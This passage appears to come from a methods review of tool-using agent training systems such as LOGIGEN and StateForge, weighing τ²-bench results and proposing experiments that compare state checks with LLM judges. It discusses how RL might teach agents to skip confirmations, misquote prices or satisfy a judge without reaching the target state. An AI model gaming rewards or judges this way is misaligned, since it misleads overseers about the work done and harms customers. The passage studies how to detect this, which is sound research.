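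The benchmark is of little use for comparing models near the top of its scale. StateForge's 4B model after RL completes 42 of the 50 airline tasks (84%), as does its 9B model both after SFT and after RL. The remaining eight tasks may be unusually hard, or their targets may be wrong.

If RL taught an agent to skip confirmations or misquote prices, neither the state-based reward used in training nor the database part of τ²-bench would detect it. Repeating Cao and colleagues' search for violations in successful attempts, with each model before and after RL, would show whether violations become more common.

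### Which parts the experiments tested

Zeng and colleagues write that their scores "decisively validate the holistic design" of LOGIGEN. The comparison with other systems shows that LOGIGEN works well as a whole, but they report no separate experiments for most of its distinctive parts.

| System | What the experiments varied | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| LOGIGEN | Training stage, turn-aware GRPO, temperature of the simulated user | Rules compiled into triggers, initial states near a limit, reference runs found through conversation, the state check itself |
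| StateForge | Training stage, trajectory type, source of the data | The audit of requests, exact matching as a filter, the penalty for unwanted changes |
| Agent World Model | Source of the verdict, number of environments, length of visible history | Comparison with a target state from a reference run |
| Davinci-Tool | Mix of data sources, DPO | The verification of demonstrations |

The effect of starting near a limit would be easy to test. A developer could start trips in the travel portal with no flights in one version and two in the other, redo the reference runs, and train on equal numbers of tasks from each. Starting near a limit should produce more refusals, and the test should include tasks where the agent has to handle a refusal.

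A useful test of compiled policies would compare triggers with an environment that accepts every write, where the rules appear only in the written policy. This would show whether agents learn anything from having calls rejected that they don't learn from reading the rules. Comparing triggers with Python functions would be less informative, because if both reject the same calls with the same messages, the agent can't tell them apart and should learn the same thing from both.

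### Isolating the effect of the checker

The closest existing study, by Wang and colleagues, compared rewards from code, from an LLM judge, and from both together. It kept the tasks and models fixed, but the code-only reward gave no partial credit and had no target state to compare with.

A cleaner experiment could use LOGIGEN's tasks, which already have target states. For SFT, the teacher would make several attempts at each task, and every checker would assess the same attempts. The developer would then train copies of one base model on equal amounts of text from each of four selections:

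- attempts that match the target state
- attempts accepted by a judge that reads only the trajectory
- attempts accepted by a judge that also sees the database changes
- attempts chosen at random

As far as possible, all four selections should cover the same tasks. Otherwise, a strict checker's selection might give worse results only because the checker accepts fewer solutions to hard tasks.

For RL, every copy would start from the same checkpoint and get the same tasks, simulated customer and number of attempts, with a reward of 0 or 1. The developer would record every checker's verdict on each attempt but use only one checker's verdict for the reward. If the judge accepted a growing share of attempts while the share that matched the target stayed flat, that would be strong evidence that agents learn to satisfy a judge.

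One more RL run would separate the effect of bias in the judge's verdicts from the effect of random noise. It would use the state check but randomly flip enough verdicts to match the judge's rates of false accepts and false rejects. If the judge-trained model did worse than this one, the judge's errors probably follow a pattern the agent can exploit.

To avoid favouring any of the checkers, the final test should use unfamiliar tools and a different simulated customer, and people should review a sample of attempts for policy violations without knowing which model produced them. The formula above gives about 3,200 tasks for a standard error of one point. That is far more than τ²-bench has, but LOGIGEN could supply that many from environments held out of training. Each version would also need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could be larger than the effect of the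 checker.
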